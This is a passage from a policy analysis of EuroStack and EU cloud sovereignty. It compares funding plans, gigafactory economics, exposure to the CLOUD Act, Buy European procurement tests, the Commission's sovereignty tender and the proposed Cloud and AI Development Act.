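The report's European Sovereign Tech Fund and the Commission's InvestAI both have headline totals that combine public and private money.

| Plan | Headline total | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Fund | €10 billion at first, €150 billion in five years, €300 billion in ten | No fixed share |
| InvestAI | €200 billion | €50 billion, initially from existing EU programmes |
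| Gigafactory call | €30 billion | €10 billion, with about €1 billion committed in July 2026 |

The Sovereign Tech Fund is larger than InvestAI, but it has to cover the whole stack, while InvestAI is only for AI. Neither starts with much new money. Bria and colleagues would raise the fund's first €10 billion partly from existing EU research and digital programmes, along with national and private contributions. The Commission also drew InvestAI's initial funding from existing programmes. Private companies and investors pledged the other €150 billion of InvestAI's total.

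EuroStack's cost to governments depends on how much private investment each public euro attracts. Bria and colleagues point to an earlier EU investment fund that turned €35 billion of public money into more than €500 billion of total investment, or at least €14 for every public euro. At that rate, €300 billion of total investment would require about €21 billion from taxpayers. The Commission hopes for only €3 of total investment per public euro in its gigafactory call, which would put the public share at €100 billion. The lower rate is probably the better guide for AI computing, because chips lose value much faster than the roads and power lines that earlier funds could support.

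The €300 billion looks less unusual now than it did in February 2025. In November 2026, von der Leyen estimated that Europe needs at least €500 billion. Her figure is an estimate of need rather than a budget, and accounts differ on what it covers. Sputnik describes it as the investment needed for technological sovereignty, while B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026), a Danish newspaper article, describes it as investment in computing power.

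The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, has estimated that EuroStack would cost more than €5 trillion, over 16 times the report's own total of €300 billion. A sum that large makes sense only as the price of replacing American technology across most of the economy, which neither strand of EuroStack proposes. The group is funded by American technology companies, which would lose business if EuroStack succeeded.

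The EuroStack Initiative avoids defending a spending total. Its plan to redirect companies' existing spending would need less public money, but it suits cloud services better than chips, because a company can move a cloud contract in stages, while a chip factory costs billions before it makes its first sale.

### Would gigafactories find enough customers?

Von der Leyen launched InvestAI at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. A month later, EuroStack's signatories called the summit's announcements "positive" but warned that Europe would still fall behind without radical change. They proposed creating demand first, through public purchasing.

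The Initiative's founders had already criticised EU programmes for paying for prototypes that never became products. In their pitch paper, Berjon and colleagues proposed choosing and judging publicly funded projects by their commercial results. A gigafactory would meet that standard only if enough customers paid to use it.

Unused capacity raises the price a gigafactory must charge to cover its costs. At €43,000 per chip, spread over five years, construction costs about €1 for every hour that a chip is available. If customers use only half of those hours, the gigafactory must recover about €2 from each hour it sells. This is close to the $2 an hour rental price that DeepSeek assumed in 2024, and it does not include electricity, staff or profit. Public bodies could help by reserving computing time in advance, but they would then carry the risk that nobody needs it.

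The Commission argues that Europe cannot wait for demand to appear. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity". In the report that McNeil cites, the Commission warned that European businesses and public authorities would otherwise keep relying on American AI providers, and that this would hurt European firms struggling to work at the frontier. The argument has some force, because a European developer cannot win customers with a model it cannot train or run.

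European ownership would answer one of Berjon and colleagues' main objections to data centres that hyperscalers build in Europe and call "sovereign". It would not remove the dependence on American chips, but chips installed in Europe are harder to cut off than a service on an American cloud. If the US government banned exports, they would keep working, though the gigafactory would fall behind as they aged. A hospital using it would have time to prepare, perhaps years, whereas the customers who lost Fable 5 in June had only hours.

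## What would make a cloud European, and who would have to buy it?

A data centre's location in Europe does not determine who controls it. Amazon has announced €7.8 billion for a "sovereign cloud" in the German state of Brandenburg, according to Bria and colleagues, and Amazon will still own it. Both strands of EuroStack call for public bodies to buy more from European providers, but they disagree about what counts as a European provider and how strongly to push public bodies to buy from them.

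### One ministry, three kinds of cloud

Suppose a German ministry keeps its case files in a data centre near Frankfurt that belongs to the German subsidiary of an American company. A US prosecutor investigating fraud thinks the files contain evidence. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, the prosecutor can get a warrant from an American judge and serve it on the parent company. If the parent can obtain the files from its subsidiary, it has to hand them over, even though they have never left Germany.

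The company can challenge the warrant, and the Act does not require it to break encryption. If only the ministry holds the keys, the company can hand over only encrypted data. This protection is harder to maintain when AI is used, because a model normally needs a file's readable text to summarise it.

Under EU data protection law, a foreign court's order alone does not justify handing over personal data, so the company may have to break one law to obey the other. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. He added that such a transfer had never happened.

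The CLOUD Act covers access to data, while the power to interrupt a service comes from other laws, such as those on sanctions and export controls. *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (Meyers, 2026) gives the example of judges at the International Criminal Court who lost access to electronic payments and other services because of US sanctions.

The ministry therefore has to ask about more than location.

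| Question | American provider's German data centre | European operator using American software | European-owned provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the files? | Germany | Germany | Germany |
| Who runs the service? | The American company or its subsidiary | A European company | A European company |
| Who owns the operator? | American shareholders | Mostly Europeans, sometimes with an American partner | Mostly Europeans |
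| Can a US court demand the files? | Yes | Perhaps, if an American partner can get at them | Usually not |
| What could a US export ban stop? | The whole service | Software updates and support | New chips and some software |

European ownership usually keeps a cloud provider outside the reach of the US CLOUD Act, but it doesn't guarantee this, because the Act can also apply to a European company that does enough business in the United States.

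The EuroStack Initiative uses "sovereignty-washing" for the practice of labelling non-European services as European. The data centre near Frankfurt would be a simple case if its owner advertised it as sovereign. In the statement that launched its foundation, EuroStack applied the term more widely, to projects whose backers talk of independence "while relying on non-European infrastructure". That could include European companies such as Deutsche Telekom and Italy's TIM, which have developed cloud services with Microsoft and Google. Bria and colleagues also want a clearer definition of "sovereign cloud" to prevent misleading labels.

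### Can small providers work as one large cloud?

SovereignCloud, the report's cloud component, would connect existing European providers in a federation. If the ministry needs 900 servers for a month and three providers have 300, 400 and 500 to spare, none of them can take the job alone. But if all three use the same technical interfaces, the ministry can split the work among them, and later move it away from any provider that raises its price. Bria and colleagues would therefore require cloud companies to offer open interfaces. They also want small "edge" data centres close to users, which could cut delays by up to half.

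Federation pools capacity, but each provider still buys its own chips and pays its own engineers, so none of them gets a hyperscaler's discounts. The ministry also needs someone to take responsibility when a service that runs across three companies fails. Some work, such as training a large model, is hard to divide across distant sites.

Europe tried federation before, when Germany and France started Gaia-X in 2019 to link cloud providers through common standards. Bria and colleagues credit it with pilot projects and a framework for cooperation, but they say it was slow, too broad and tended to neglect the cloud infrastructure itself. Many participants also relied on American hyperscalers, which left the project's purpose unclear.

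The Initiative blames the hyperscalers' presence more directly. Caffarra and colleagues write that Gaia-X's members spent years debating architecture while the hyperscalers took part and shaped the standards. In *European Digital Sovereignty is an Industrial Project*, Caffarra (2025) accuses the Commission of having "poisoned the well" by giving in to the hyperscalers' requests to join. Keeping them out would have removed one conflict of interest but would not have made the remaining members agree any faster.

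Bria and colleagues would build SovereignCloud on two later projects. The first, IPCEI-CIS, is a state-supported cloud research programme that the Commission approved in 2023. It involves over 100 companies and research institutions in 12 countries, with €1.2 billion in state aid and an expected €1.4 billion in private investment. The second, 8ra, aims to join many providers' data centres into a single network. IPCEI-CIS pays for software and services rather than data centres. They also warn that follow-up projects may not produce results until 2030.

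Berjon and colleagues dismissed IPCEI-CIS a month before the report appeared, writing that such programmes had "produced no impact on the ground". That was harsh on a project little more than a year old, but the report and the pitch paper agree that Europe has funded research more successfully than products.

To create customers, Bria and colleagues propose a "Europe-first, comply-or-explain" rule, which would require public bodies to choose a European cloud or explain why they didn't. They want half of public cloud spending to go to "EU-based providers" by 2030, and €500 million a year in government purchases for five to seven years. The total for those purchases, €2.5 billion to €3.5 billion, is less than half of what Amazon plans to spend in Brandenburg. The cloud recommendations do not name anyone to check the explanations. They also do not define "EU-based", so Amazon's German subsidiary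 might count towards the target.

### The Initiative's test for a European supplier

The Initiative has a much stricter definition. Its programme has three parts. "Buy European" would direct public orders to European suppliers. "Sell European" is a call for those suppliers to combine their products into packages that customers want. "Fund European" would bring in mainly private investment, with public money filling the gaps.

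The EuroStack Industry Initiative's *A Proposed Framework for a "Buy European" Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025) sets out a test with five dimensions for what would make a cloud European. Volunteers wrote the paper and say it does not necessarily represent every signatory of the campaign's open letter.

| Dimension | Main requirements | Role in a tender |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction and governance | Ultimate parent in the EU, EEA or EFTA; Europeans hold most voting rights; no foreign blocking stake; protection from foreign laws | Pass or fail |
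| Technical | Open standards, mostly open-source software, code that outsiders can inspect | Minimum level, then points |
| Operational | Data centres, control systems and staff with privileged access all in Europe | Minimum level, then points |
| Data | All data, backups and logs in Europe; technical measures that stop the provider reading them | Minimum level, then points |
| Economic | More than half of research and development for the core technology in Europe | Mainly extra points |

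The ministry would check the first dimension before looking at quality or price. The American company's subsidiary would fail this check because of its parent, however good its encryption. Providers that pass would then have to meet minimum levels that depend on how sensitive the work is. National security data would need the highest rating in all three middle dimensions, while citizens' health records would need it for data and operations.

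Under the geographic criteria, a Swiss company could qualify because Switzerland belongs to EFTA, but a British one could not. The Initiative's earlier white paper also accepted suppliers from EU candidate countries, according to Open Future's *Leveraging Public Spending for Digital Sovereignty* (2025). The later framework leaves them out, so a Ukrainian company would have lost its eligibility between May and September 2025.

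The rule would apply only to public buyers of strategic digital technology, such as cloud and AI. The one general exception is when "no viable European alternative exists". The framework sets no quota. Elsewhere the Initiative talks about redirecting "a portion" of public demand, and Caffarra has tentatively suggested 30% of the roughly €70 billion that public bodies spend on IT each year, or €21 billion.

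### What about private companies?

Public orders alone would not affect most of the market. In January 2025, Berjon and colleagues wanted to formally require European companies, as well as public bodies, to buy European for part of their needs. By March 2026, the Initiative had dropped the idea. Caffarra and colleagues now write that private buyers cannot be required to buy European and need business reasons to switch.

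EuroStack's proposals describe a "first-mover disadvantage" in leaving American clouds. The first bank to leave pays to rebuild its software and retrain its staff, while its competitors wait and learn from its mistakes. If every bank waits, European providers have too few customers to improve. Consultants who could help banks move often earn commissions from the large American cloud providers, so they have little reason to encourage it.

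The proposed answer is a "buyers' alliance", in which companies in one industry or country place part of their orders together. They would share the cost of moving and have more influence over what providers build. Caffarra and colleagues suggest starting with a package that prepares companies to recover if their usual provider fails. This is a sensible start because a bank can buy a backup without leaving its current cloud. The alliances are still an idea for discussion, with small pilots to follow.

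### How did the Commission score sovereignty?

The Commission has tested its own definition by buying cloud services. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025, scores providers on eight objectives. Supply chain counts for 20% of the score; strategic control, operations and technology for 15% each; law, data and AI, and security for 10% each; and environmental sustainability for 5%.

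A weighted average can hide a serious weakness. For example, a provider with no protection from foreign law but full marks for everything else would score 90%, ahead of a provider with 80% on every objective. To prevent this, a buyer can set a minimum level for each objective and reject any bid that falls below it.

Euractiv reported that the Initiative preferred a "sequential, gated approach" that begins with EU jurisdiction. Caffarra nevertheless called the tender "a start". Martin Hullin of the Bertelsmann Stiftung wanted the Commission to make the score more precise with qualitative criteria.

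In April 2026, the Commission awarded four contracts in the tender, which is worth up to €180 million over six years. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) lists the winners:

- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with the French companies OVHcloud and Clever Cloud
- STACKIT, the cloud business of Germany's Schwarz Group
- Scaleway, which belongs to France's Iliad Group
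- Belgium's Proximus, with services from S3NS, Clarence and Mistral

S3NS is a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud. The Initiative's framework treats dependence on a foreign company's technology licences as a form of foreign control, so it would probably exclude S3NS. The Commission accepted S3NS as part of a European-led bid.

The tender is small. Meyers reports that member states have agreements with the American cloud giants worth at least €10.8 billion, 60 times the value of the tender. Still, the tender gives other public buyers a working example and a list of providers that have passed.

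### What would the new cloud law change?

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would extend this approach to all 27 member states. The European Commission wants a single set of sovereignty levels for cloud services. Each government would assess the risks of its public services and decide which level each one needs. According to Meyers, a provider at the lowest level would have to store and process data in the EU. Higher levels would require more independence from foreign governments and companies.

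Public buyers could also place joint orders and favour bids that add value in the EU, with particular attention to smaller European providers. A separate part of the law would make data centres easier to build, with the aim of tripling EU capacity in five to seven years, which requires growth of 17% to 25% a year. Faster construction would help Amazon as much as OVHcloud unless the final rules distinguish between data centres by owner.

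| | EuroStack report | EuroStack Initiative | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Buy European or explain | Buy European unless no viable alternative exists | Match the provider's independence to the risk |
| Who counts as European | "EU-based" providers | Providers under European ownership, control and law | Depends on the sovereignty level |
| Amount | Half of public cloud spending by 2030 | No fixed quota | 1–10% of government cloud contracts closed to non-EU providers |
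| Room for American companies | Up to half of spending, or more with good explanations | Little, where the rule applies | Most contracts |

The proposal shares several ideas with EuroStack, including a common definition of sovereignty, public purchasing to build demand, and support for open source. It is also a regulation, as the Initiative had asked, which applies directly in every member state. But the Initiative wanted its own framework to be the law's binding technical basis, and the Commission did not accept the framework's central part, the ownership test for every strategic purchase.

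American companies could still compete for much of the market. Meyers expects the United States to be among the "trusted" countries whose providers can qualify for at least some levels. The Commission's own estimate of 1–10% depends on how governments apply the law. If that share of the €10.8 billion in existing agreements were reserved for European providers, it would amount to between €108 million and €1.08 billion, compared with €5.4 billion under the report's target. The comparison is rough because European companies could also win contracts that remain open to everyone.

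The law could go further than the Initiative in one respect, because the Commission could extend the rules to private companies in critical sectors such as energy. But Meyers finds it unclear how the rules would apply to AI. A ministry could comply by using a European cloud and still run an American model on it.

Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, must both approve the law. In November 2026, members of Parliament said it should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its tech industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). The second aim is closer to EuroStack's position than to the Commission's, which justifies excluding foreign companies only as a way to reduce risk.

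Governments are divided over whether to favour European suppliers. Caffarra and colleagues see France, Germany and the Netherlands moving towards doing so in their own purchasing. In 2025, Caffarra warned that the Nordic and Baltic countries, Eastern Europe and Italy might vote against Buy European rules in a separate reform of procurement law. Opposition from these countries could weaken the cloud law as well.

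### Would public bodies pay more for less?

CERRE's *The Role of European Preference in Europe's Economic Strategy* (2026) warns that a preference for European suppliers can reduce competition and leave public bodies with higher prices or worse products. Suppose an American-owned provider offers the ministry a service for €10 million, and the only European bidder asks for €13 million. Under the report's rule, the ministry could take the cheaper offer and explain why. Under the Initiative's framework, it would reject the American-owned bid before seeing the price, unless the 30% premium meant the European offer was not "viable", a term the framework does not define.

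Caffarra replies that Buy European would increase competition. This could be true over several years, if public orders keep companies in business that would otherwise close, but it does not help the ministry with this year's tender. Caffarra and colleagues also dispute that American services are better value, arguing that hyperscalers sell large bundles of features that most customers barely use. They add that the lowest price does not include the risk of losing the service.

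The Initiative has given mixed answers on the quality of European services. In its letter of May 2025, EuroStack wrote that there was "no question" about European suppliers' ability to deliver. A few weeks later, Caffarra conceded that some of their products were much less advanced than the hyperscalers', and others did not exist. Caffarra's answer is more believable and fits the Initiative's argument, because European suppliers would need guaranteed customers less if their services were already as good. Meyers describes the policy as a bet that extra demand will improve European suppliers more than it harms their customers in the meantime.

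### Trade retaliation and national champions

The EU has signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which forbids discrimination against suppliers from other signatories, including the United States. The EuroStack Industry Initiative relies on the agreement's exception for purchases "indispensable for national security". That argument is strong for a defence ministry but weak for a town library's booking system, so a rule covering all public cloud services would require a very broad reading of the exception.

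Caffarra calls the legal worry a "red herring" and says that American trade experts do not expect the United States to sue. But the United States could retaliate with tariffs without suing. The Commission left an explicit Buy European mandate out of the law to avoid US retaliation, according to the Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026).

A mandate to buy European could also favour national suppliers that are too small to compete abroad. CERRE expects this because most public contracts already go to bidders from the buyer's own country. Meyers reports that earlier national schemes had this effect in the EU's largest countries. The Initiative responds by proposing a single EU-wide definition, so that a provider that qualifies in Germany also qualifies in Poland. This would remove a legal barrier, but Polish officials may still choose a Polish company.

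Caffarra does not expect the winners to become too powerful, because European providers are so small that they are more concerned with survival. That is a fair description of most of them, but less so of the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Strict rules also favour companies that can afford lawyers and auditors. Meyers thinks American providers may find it easier than small European ones to comply with the new law outside the reserved contracts.

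### A European cloud with American chips

The Schwarz Group is also behind one of the most ambitious industry attempts at a European cloud. On 3 November 2026, its IT division, Schwarz Digits, and the French supercomputer maker Bull announced a memorandum of understanding to build AI and cloud infrastructure together, from servers to software. According to Stan (2026), in *Bull and Schwarz Digits plan a sovereign European AI and cloud stack*, Bull would make the servers at its factory in Angers, and Schwarz Digits would provide the STACKIT cloud.

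The factory and the cloud already exist, but the companies have not yet built the joint system. They have agreed to sell Bull's AI platform through STACKIT's online marketplace and intend to design servers together later. Bull built JUPITER, which uses American chips, and the new servers will probably need them too.

ECIPE's *EuroStack's Hypocrisy* accuses the campaign of demanding European autonomy while relying on US technology. The Initiative's framework is open to this charge because its requirements conflict. Under the pass-or-fail test, a provider's service must not be exposed to disruption through foreign export controls. Read literally, that would exclude any cloud that needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips. But the operational dimension only requires a provider to have a plan for coping with its dependence on foreign hardware.

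The Commission had the same problem in its own tender. Meyers reports that no European company could meet the strictest standard, which allowed no hardware under non-European control. The proposed law relaxes that requirement but keeps a demanding one for software. For the most sensitive contracts, no foreign country or company may control the design, development or maintenance of any component. Proving this would take European providers a lot of work, and governments could set the rules aside if the cost were disproportionate.

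European ownership is still worth having without European chips, because it would put the ministry's files beyond the reach of most US warrants.
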